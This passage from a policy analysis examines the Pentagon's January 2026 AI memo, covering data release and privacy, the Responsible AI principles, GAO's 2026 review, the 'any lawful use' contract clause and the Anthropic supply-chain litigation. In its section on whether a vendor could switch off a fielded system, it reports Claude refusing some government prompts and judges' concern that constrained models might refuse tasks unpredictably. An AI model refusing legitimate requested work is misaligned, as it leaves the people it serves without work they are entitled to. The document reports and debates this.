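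However, releasing data can reveal more than either office expects. One fuel delivery may not be secret, but thousands together could show where a unit is preparing to fight. AI makes this problem, known as aggregation, worse because an agent can read and combine far more records than a person could. In 2020 the Department of Defense told data stewards to check for aggregation risks and wanted a full audit trail of who used which data. In 2023 it asked components to review their aggregation policies. Hegseth did not mention the problem, although he ordered the department to enforce its data decrees, one of which covers security.

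He also left "valid purpose" undefined. "Cleared users" might include contractors, since they can hold security clearances and Hegseth complained at Starbase that companies could not see the stranded data. The September 2026 software instruction provides some protection. It bars staff from entering non-public code and technical documents into unapproved AI tools and calls for contracts that stop companies from training outside models on government data.

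The Pentagon may soon rely partly on AI to protect sensitive data. In October, it launched a pilot to use AI in managing classification and sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Faster labeling could free data that has been held back because nobody had time to review it. But if the AI gave a secret document too low a classification, the CDAO could follow every rule and still release it to people without the right clearance.

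Privacy gets less attention in the AI memo than in the earlier strategies. The Pentagon holds medical, pay and family records for millions of people. In 2020 the department listed privacy among the reasons to restrict data, and in 2023 it promised "transparent governance" to address risks to privacy and civil liberties. Hegseth's only limit on the CDAO's power was "security guidelines". The Privacy Act still applies, and it generally limits access to personal records within an agency to staff who need them for their duties. Michael told DefenseScoop that the department would follow existing laws and regulations on surveillance and security as it adopts frontier AI.

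Despite his assurance, the Board can still waive privacy rules that exist only in Pentagon policy. The seven-day limit also puts pressure on offices to share files when they are unsure whether they may. If they refuse a CDAO request, they must justify the refusal to an under secretary within a week, but the memo does not require them to justify agreeing.

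## What became of the Responsible AI commitments?

The Pentagon's commitments on ethical AI are internal policy, like the privacy rules that the Barrier Removal Board can waive, so Hegseth could have cancelled them in the January 2026 memo. He left them in place but gave the term "Responsible AI" a new meaning and ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo.

### The five principles

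The department adopted its AI Ethical Principles on 21 February 2020, during Trump's first term. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had recommended them. It had worked on them for 15 months and consulted AI experts, defense leaders and the public, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*.

The Department of Defense (2021) repeated the definitions in a memo from Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks:

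- Responsible: staff use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and answer for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias".
- Traceable: the people involved understand the technology and how it works in operations, and others can audit the methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
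- Governable: systems do their intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and let people switch them off if they misbehave.

Suppose the Army uses a program to find enemy trucks in drone video. Under these principles, a commander remains responsible for what the Army does with the results. The developers check whether the program works as well in forests as in the deserts where they filmed most of the training footage, and keep records of that footage. Testers measure how often it mistakes other vehicles for enemy trucks. Operators can shut it down if it starts flagging ambulances as enemy trucks.

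The "Reliable" principle is easier to apply to this kind of program than to a language model. Testers can define the truck finder's one use and measure its errors. GenAI.mil offers general-purpose models to as many as three million people, who might ask for a translation, a budget or a battle plan. Nobody can list every use in advance. The department could still apply the principle by testing a model separately for each important task, but Hegseth did not discuss this in the memo.

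### The six tenets and the pathway

The principles set out aims without assigning any work. In her memo of 26 May 2021, Hicks added six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice:

1. Governance: create oversight within each component and across the department.
2. Warfighter trust: train users, and build a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and user feedback.
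3. Product and acquisition lifecycle: give staff the tools and policies to manage risk while they develop, buy and use AI.
4. Requirements validation: write Responsible AI into the formal requirements for new systems.
5. Ecosystem: work with other agencies, universities, companies and allies, and promote international norms.
6. Workforce: train and keep staff who understand Responsible AI.

Hicks also set up a Responsible AI Working Council of colonels and civilians of equivalent rank. Its members came from the military departments and from offices meant to raise objections, including the General Counsel, the Inspector General, the operational test office and the privacy office. She gave the council 150 days, until 23 October 2021, to finish a plan. She signed it in June 2022, about eight months late.

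That plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, divided the work into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to particular offices. GAO explains that the CDAO was to write guidance and the components were to carry most of it out with their own people and money. One of the first tasks the components finished was appointing leads for Responsible AI.

The pathway's best-known product is a set of online assessments and examples. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) describes it as a "voluntary process" for comparing a project with the principles and improving it. The toolkit's core is a six-step assessment called SHIELD, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023). A second toolkit followed for generative AI.

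According to MeriTalk, when the first toolkit came out, Margie Palmieri, then the CDAO's deputy, reduced Responsible AI to three questions: whether the AI does what it should, whether it avoids doing what it shouldn't, and whether users know how to use it properly. An engineer would ask the same questions about other new technology, such as a radar.

### Trust as a route to speed

In the pathway, the department argued that Responsible AI would speed up adoption. GAO summarizes the reasoning as trust and accuracy overcoming "uncertainty and hesitancy". A soldier who doesn't know how often a tool makes mistakes will either ignore it or check everything by hand, which saves no time. If testers find where the tool fails and trainers explain it, the soldier can learn when to rely on the tool and when to check it. Wider use would then justify the weeks spent on testing.

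Radha Plumb, who later ran the CDAO, made the same argument for the generative AI toolkit. The CDAO quoted Plumb as saying that faster use of AI "requires that our leaders and warfighters trust AI-enabled tools". GAO still accepted this reasoning in October 2026, when it wrote that responsible development matters because it lets troops adopt AI "quickly and confidently".

The argument is stronger for targeting tools than for chatbots. Millions of people use chatbots at home without reading a test report, so office workers may adopt GenAI.mil just because it is convenient. Someone whose life depends on a targeting tool has more reason to ask for evidence. The department could test the argument by giving similar units the same tool, but training only some of them and telling only those units its error rates. It could then compare how much each group uses the tool and how many of its mistakes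 they catch.

Hegseth expects confidence in AI to come from using it. He wants AI "in operators' hands" first, with feedback from them "within days not years". This approach can work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. It is less suited to catching rare but serious failures, since a unit may use a tool for months before one occurs.

### What Hegseth put under the same name

Hegseth titled his paragraph on the subject "Clarifying 'Responsible AI' at the DoW - Out with Utopian Idealism ...". He did not say which earlier policies he considered utopian. The Department of War memo then gives two tests for AI models:

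- The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts".
- The department must use models without usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications".

Neither of Hegseth's two tests covers safety, reliability or human control, so a model could pass both and still fail at the job the Army bought it for. The tests also concern what AI companies do to their models and write into their terms, while most of the 2020 principles describe the department's own duties, such as testing its systems and keeping people responsible for them.

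Hegseth's ban on "tuning" covers only tuning that is ideological and also makes a model's answers less truthful. Tuning is training that follows a language model's initial training and teaches it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and answer in a certain tone. Every commercial chatbot has gone through it. A model trained to be polite, or to refuse to help build a bomb, would seem to be allowed. But Hegseth did not define "ideological", and he opened the paragraph containing the ban by writing that diversity, equity and inclusion and "social ideology" have no place in the department. A cautious official might therefore reject more models than the wording requires.

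GAO summarized the paragraph neutrally in October 2026, writing that Hegseth's strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models free from such usage policies and made objectivity a primary criterion for buying them. Earlier in the same report, GAO defined Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing the Ethical Principles, and the Pentagon now uses the term in both senses.

### "Equitable" and "objective"

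"Equitable" is the principle most at risk from the new wording, because it resembles the "equity" that Hegseth wants to remove. But the 2020 definition is about errors caused by unintended bias. For example, an Army program trained mostly on data from men to spot signs of shock in wounded soldiers might miss more cases among women. Correcting that bias would save lives, regardless of anyone's views on diversity programs.

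The word "unintended" also leaves room for differences that the military wants. A targeting system should treat a tank and an ambulance differently.

*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommended that the Pentagon change "equitable" to "managing bias". That wording, which comes from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, might have avoided the confusion.

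Objectivity and equity can overlap. A model that gives worse medical answers about women is both less truthful and more biased, so a test that reports errors separately for men and women would serve both aims. But the 2020 principle covers all AI, including image recognition software that doesn't use prompts, while Hegseth's wording covers only "responses to user prompts", which in practice means language models and similar tools.

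### How the CDAO could measure objectivity

Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days, until 9 April 2026, to create benchmarks for model objectivity, but did not suggest what they should contain. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so that buyers can compare models.

One approach is to ask questions with known answers, such as the date of a treaty or the range of a missile, and count the mistakes. This measures accuracy, but it is of little use on subjects where informed people disagree, such as whether a past war was wise, because no answer key can settle them.

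Testers can look for political slant with paired questions. For example, they could write 1,000 pairs in which the two questions differ only in the party they mention. If a model refused 90 questions about one party and 30 about the other, the gap in refusal rates would be six percentage points. A model that refused every question would have no gap, so testers would need to combine this method with the first. They would also have to decide how large a gap is acceptable, which is partly a political choice.

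Outsiders can check a published benchmark for slant, but companies can train their models to pass it. A secret one is harder to game, but a company that lost a contract because of it could not tell whether the test was fair. Either kind would run automatically and could fit within the 30-day window for new models. Both would test for political even-handedness but leave out most of what a military buyer needs to know, such as whether a model calculates fuel loads correctly.

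It is unclear whether the CDAO met the April deadline. In October 2026, the Pentagon's principal director for pricing, contracting and acquisition policy sent acquisition leaders guidance to support Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in the purchase of AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Because the guidance contains instructions for buyers rather than a benchmark, it doesn't show whether the CDAO met the deadline, but it does show that the department was still working on the policy six months later.

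### Which documents remain in force

Hegseth did not withdraw any earlier Responsible AI document by name. CDAO's undated web page *Responsible AI* states that "we do not develop or deploy AI capabilities unless they are aligned" with the principles, and it links to the pathway and both toolkits. The department's 2020 announcement of the principles now carries a notice that some of its information "may be outdated". That notice appears on a historical collection of the department's web pages and does not repeal anything.

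| Document | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI Ethical Principles, February 2020 | Not withdrawn; GAO still based its definition of Responsible AI on them in October |
| Hicks's memo with the six tenets, May 2021 | GAO still used the tenets to examine AI projects |
| Implementation pathway, June 2022 | Unfinished, with 29 of 64 lines of effort incomplete in April |
| Responsible AI Toolkit, November 2023 | Not withdrawn, and voluntary |
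| CDAO charter, November 2024 | Under revision, with completion expected by April 2027 |

Hegseth's order to the CDAO to align "all existing AI policy guidance" could still change much of this. He set no deadline and did not require the CDAO to publish the changes. Officials told GAO that the CDAO's policy branch plans to write new AI policies or adjust old ones "in accordance with executive branch guidance", which suggests the work was not complete.

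The order leaves the CDAO a lot of discretion. Guidance that allows companies to limit lawful military use of their products has to change. Guidance on bias could stay if the CDAO treats bias as a matter of accuracy. What happens to guidance on testing is harder to predict, because Hegseth called for eliminating "blockers" in testing but did not say which tests he meant. The Barrier Removal Board could also exempt individual projects from any of the five principles, since none of them comes from a statute.

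The department can make a voluntary toolkit irrelevant without repealing it, because a project leader who reports on speed every month has little reason to complete an assessment that nobody requires.

### GAO's review of October 2026

The fullest evidence on how the commitments have worked in practice comes from GAO's report of 14 October 2026 (GAO-27-107837). A Senate committee asked for the review in 2024, before Hegseth's memo. GAO worked on it from September 2024 to October 2026, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny. GAO interviewed officials, studied documents and surveyed ten components: the five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies. Each component answered questions about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents.

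EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives most of the survey results.

| Survey result | Components, out of ten |
| --- | --- |
| Had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 |
| Had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
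| Had identified operational risks | 6 |
| Said no requirements for the system matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

The components had made more progress creating committees than changing what they required of AI systems. In four of the ten cases, a developer could have met every formal requirement without any of those requirements reflecting the Responsible AI tenets. But GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which probably has more uses of AI than the 378 it has reported.

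Two military services described problems that the memo may make worse. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where Hegseth wants to deploy leading models. The Air Force reported a lack of transparency about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. This makes the "traceable" principle hard to satisfy, and the department now depends on such models much more than it did in 2020.

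GAO also found that the Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four components said that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff, for instance, had trouble coordinating work from the pathway. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter that sets out members' duties or how often they meet, so GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

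A 2023 memo authorized ten posts in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three people were in place by February 2026. The Pentagon's components are supposed to do most of the work of reviewing its 378 known uses of AI, but they rely on the division for tools and advice. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring that followed the CDAO's move under Emil Michael.

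Almost four years after Hicks signed the pathway, 29 of its 64 lines of effort (45%) were incomplete. Hegseth's memo was only three months old by then, so it cannot explain most of the delay. He inherited a weak program. The council had stopped meeting before Trump returned to office, and in November 2024 the Department of Defense Inspector General had found important documents on AI governance overdue. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the memo was written, so GAO's review provides little evidence of how the memo has affected the program.

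GAO made two recommendations to the department:

- give the Working Council a charter
- address the staffing needs of the Responsible AI Division

The Pentagon agreed with both by email but gave no completion date. Its agreement on staffing is hard to reconcile with what CDAO officials had told GAO about the vacancies.

GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and staff. One of these probably concerns the AI workforce, which the Pentagon has never fully defined. According to GAO, the department planned in 2024 to label the relevant jobs in its personnel records by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish.

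### Whether law and the chain of command are enough

In his paragraph, Hegseth implies that the law should be the only limit on how the military uses the models it buys. Michael similarly assured reporters that the department would follow existing law as it adopted frontier AI. In NSPM-11, Trump likewise made commanders and agency heads responsible for the use of AI.

There is a serious argument for this position. The Constitution, federal statutes and the law of war bind the armed forces whatever tools they use, and courts-martial can punish people who break the law. Commanders already answer for weapons they did not design. The 2020 principles carry no penalties of their own, and words like "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Supporters of Hegseth's approach could also point to GAO's finding that, after years of councils, tenets and toolkits, some components still did not know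 whether anyone would monitor their systems.

Hicks answered part of this argument in 2021, when she wrote that the principles "build on and complement" existing legal, ethical and safety frameworks. The law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, but it does not set an acceptable error rate for image recognition software or make a developer record where the training data came from. A commander who receives a list of targets needs that kind of information to judge whether an attack is lawful. Without it, the commander is still responsible but is less likely to make the right decision.

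Critics of NSPM-11, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, also doubt that promises to obey the law are enough without specific safeguards. Vinh Nguyen's question of who decides which uses are lawful applies here too. If the department's own lawyers decide, and the records stay secret, a court may never get to review their decision.

The critics are right that law alone does not produce the tests and records that lawful decisions depend on. Principles need staff and deadlines to produce them, and the Pentagon had not given its principles enough of either before Hegseth arrived.

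Congress could make some of the commitments harder to ignore. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in October 2026 senators from both parties proposed a bill on the Pentagon's oversight of commercial frontier models already in use. The bill would require new reporting, which the Barrier Removal Board could not waive if the bill became law. It would also require the Secretary to write guidance for large AI contractors, but that guidance would be voluntary, like the 2023 toolkit.

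## What does the demand for any lawful use change for AI companies?

Before the January 2026 memo, AI companies sold their models to the Pentagon under their own usage rules. Hegseth ordered the department to stop accepting rules that limit lawful military use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two of its limits, and the resulting litigation was still going on in November 2026.

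### How companies sold AI before the memo

A usage policy lists what a customer may not do with a company's models. A customer that breaks the policy breaks the contract, and the company can usually end the service or sue. Separately, a model may refuse a request because of its training, even if the contract allows it.

The CDAO made agreements with four makers of frontier models in 2025: OpenAI in June, and Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in July. The department could spend up to $200 million on each agreement but did not commit to spending that much. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

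American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model.

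The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, one of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin found that the department had not identified any supply-chain risk from the company before March 2026.

### What the clause does

Hegseth wanted every Department of War contract for AI services to include standard "any lawful use" language by 8 July 2026. The department's memo does not give the clause's wording.

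Suppose a company's policy forbids customers to analyze Americans' location records in bulk, and Pentagon lawyers conclude that one such analysis is legal. The analysis would still break the contract under the old terms, but the Pentagon could go ahead under an any-lawful-use clause. If its lawyers were wrong, the company could argue that the contract did not cover the analysis, though a company that cannot see the Pentagon's prompts would probably never learn that the analysis took place.

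Under the "any lawful use" clause, a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, not a higher one written for AI (Defense One, 2026). The clause does not make anything legal that was illegal before. Signing it also does not retrain a model, so a company could still deliver software that refuses some lawful requests. The department cannot change a signed contract by memo, so it has to get the company's agreement or wait for the next contract.

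One critic, Dalton, argued in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* that the clause, together with the CDAO's new power to release data, "effectively eliminates the concept of data ownership" inside the department. This seems to go further than the text supports. Hegseth wrote about what the Pentagon may do with a company's AI, and the memo does not give companies a right to use the Pentagon's data for any lawful purpose.

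It is unclear whether the department had the clause in all its AI contracts by 8 July, but its negotiators had started asking for it before the memo. In fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, officials told the company to remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Hegseth's memo turned this negotiating position into an order for the whole department.

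### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company was also concerned that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

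Tension grew further after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael later cited the question as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

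On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security. Hegseth made this demand more than four months before his deadline for the clause.

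Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

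Hegseth made the formal determinations under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Within days, the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer gave the department up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military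 AI purchases during a war.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. She found that the government had punished the company for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond first. She also struck down the ban on all commercial activity, after the government conceded that no statute allowed it. Hegseth had also broken procedural rules. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. But Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

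The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| | California ruling, 27 August | D.C. Circuit ruling, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
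| Whose actions can create a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether Anthropic's conduct fits | No, because the law is aimed at covert sabotage | Yes, even without a bad motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A chance afterwards was enough |
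| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority interpreted "manipulate" to include training a model to refuse certain tasks. Henderson thought the other verbs in the list showed that Congress meant hostile and deceptive acts. According to *Bot Mutiny*, she thought the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to other threats.

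The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and the difference between the statutes cannot explain that disagreement.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take it, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and the designation remains in force unless a court changes it.

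Companies can therefore still do unrelated business with both Anthropic and the military. A firm that makes truck parts for the Army could use Claude to write its civilian catalog, but not for work covered by the Pentagon's exclusion. Keeping the two kinds of work separate may take more effort than it is worth. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

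### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei at their meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the department on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and the principle that humans are responsible for the use of force. He added that existing law and Pentagon policy already reflected both.

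By Altman's account, OpenAI obtained limits on the same two subjects that Anthropic cared about. But if OpenAI's contract only repeats current law and policy, its limits could loosen when Congress changes the law or the department rewrites the policy, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", according to Lin's summary. He was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, which is reason to treat his opinion with some caution.

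Less is known about Google's terms for Gemini and xAI's for Grok. The Pentagon told Anthropic in fall 2025 that it had to accept all lawful uses before Claude could go on GenAI.mil. Gemini was on the site by December, so if the department made the same demand of everyone, Google had accepted it before Hegseth wrote the memo. The same reasoning applies to Grok, which Hegseth chose for the site in January.

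On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had cleared a group of AI companies for its classified networks. Breaking Defense counts eight companies, as do Kane and Chaudhry, while other reports count seven. Some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts, which may explain the difference.

### Who should decide what is lawful

Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a Secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to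 the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic did not dispute the basic principle. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin also found that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendors. The principle is therefore a good reason to change suppliers, but it does not by itself justify labeling Anthropic a security risk.

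The Pentagon answered that Claude could still reach its systems inside other contractors' products. Lin was unconvinced, since Michael's original memo had not raised the problem and ordinary purchasing rules already let the government exclude subcontractors. But the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the cost and delay of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

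The best evidence of a veto is Michael's account, in court papers, of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He stated that Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack cannot wait for a company to respond. Lin noted that this was an offer to make exceptions to the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. But a company that grants exceptions call by call has a say in some urgent decisions, even if it never asked to approve operations in general.

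### Gaps in the law

Anthropic's case for its surveillance limit depends on the claim that the law has not kept up with AI. Suppose an agency legally holds location records, public posts and purchase histories for a million Americans. If an analyst needed one hour to profile each person, the job would take about 500 analysts a year. Few agencies would spend that much on people they do not suspect of anything. AI agents could do the same work much faster and more cheaply. In this example, the shortage of analysts has protected privacy more than the law has, and AI removes that protection without any change in the law.

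This is a serious argument for a limit, but a contract is a weak way to impose one. Anthropic's policy covered only Claude, so the Pentagon could run the same analysis on another company's model. Anthropic also could not check whether the Pentagon was complying. A statute would cover every model and could give inspectors the right to check compliance.

Until Congress passes such a law, removing the contractual limit leaves the gap open. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon could exclude a company for insisting on such limits, but neither court decided whether the two limits were wise or whether current surveillance law is adequate. Removing the limit on autonomous weapons raises a similar problem, because the Pentagon's main rules on them are its own policy, not a statute.

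### Whether a vendor could switch off a fielded system

In the March memo that justified the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Any government would have reason to worry if that were possible, because soldiers could lose a tool while they were relying on it.

The evidence before Lin did not support the government's position. Once Anthropic delivers a model for the Pentagon's systems, it cannot access, alter or shut down that model, and the model does not change by itself. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before use. The government did not rebut this, and its explanation changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk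 from new versions.

The D.C. Circuit majority relied on that second risk. Anthropic trains each version of Claude to follow its principles, and the judges noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing tasks government users requested. The Pentagon could keep an old version it had already tested, but the judges wrote that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

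Refusals of this kind do happen. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But any company's model can refuse a prompt, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models, meaning models whose inner workings can't be fully inspected. At the appeals hearing in May, Rao also used the phrase "black box" and Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those remarks would apply equally to the models that replaced Claude.

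An any-lawful-use clause would not solve this problem either, because a company can sign it in good faith and still deliver a model that refuses a lawful order in a situation nobody tested. Testing can find such refusals before troops depend on the model, but Hegseth's 30-day rule leaves less time for it.

### Free speech and the supply of vendors

Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic has a right to speak publicly about AI safety, but disagreed about whether the Pentagon punished the company for doing so.

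The ultimatum of 24 February supports the appeals court, because Hegseth told Anthropic to accept a contract term or face the designation, and he acted when it refused. Lin's evidence is that the limits had been in place for two years without trouble, and that Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth also tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defense. A disagreement over one clause does not explain a measure that broad. Most likely, the refusal triggered the punishment and the public argument made it harsher.

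Other companies now have reason to be careful. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk also being labeled a "supply chain risk." Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors may hesitate to publicize disputes with the department. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Contractors also face NSPM-11's rules on ending contracts.

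The damage to Anthropic shows what such a company could lose. Before Lin's first order in March, more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. These are the company's own figures, but the government did not rebut them in Lin's court.

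So far, the Pentagon has not run short of suppliers. Two months after it broke with Anthropic, it had at least seven companies cleared for classified work. That count doesn't reflect companies that decided not to bid or concerns that bidders kept to themselves. The withheld concerns could matter more to the military, because a model's maker often knows best where it fails. Amodei's warning that Claude was not ready for lethal autonomous warfare was partly a technical judgment, and a supplier that fears a designation might not put a similar warning in writing.

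## What does "AI-first" mean for weapons and human judgment?

Hegseth's January 2026 memo sets one general method, "AI-first", for the whole force. The method covers weapons and war plans as well as office work, and the memo has no separate rules for autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business partly because it refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

### Redesigning a task around AI

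In the Department of War memo, Hegseth uses "AI-first" to mean redesigning procedures, tactics and plans as if today's AI had existed from the start. Suppose a headquarters chooses targets for air strikes. One analyst studies drone video, another checks each building against a list of protected sites, a lawyer reviews the file, and a commander approves the strike. The headquarters could add AI to this process by giving the first analyst software that flags vehicles. An AI-first redesign would start from what AI can do, so an AI agent might analyze all the video, check the list and draft the file, leaving only the lawyer and the commander to read it. This would be faster and need fewer people, but it would remove two analysts who might have noticed a mistake.

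Hegseth told the force to "put aside legacy approaches to combat" and to use AI to "compound the lethality of our military". He did not specify which steps people must keep, so officials have to work out which old procedures are slow only because their designers had no computers and which are slow because the designers wanted a second person to check the first one's work.

The earlier strategies presented AI as a way to help people do their jobs. In 2018 the Pentagon promised that AI would "empower, not replace" those who serve. The Department of the Air Force says the 2023 strategy is meant to help leaders and troops "make rapid, well-informed decisions".

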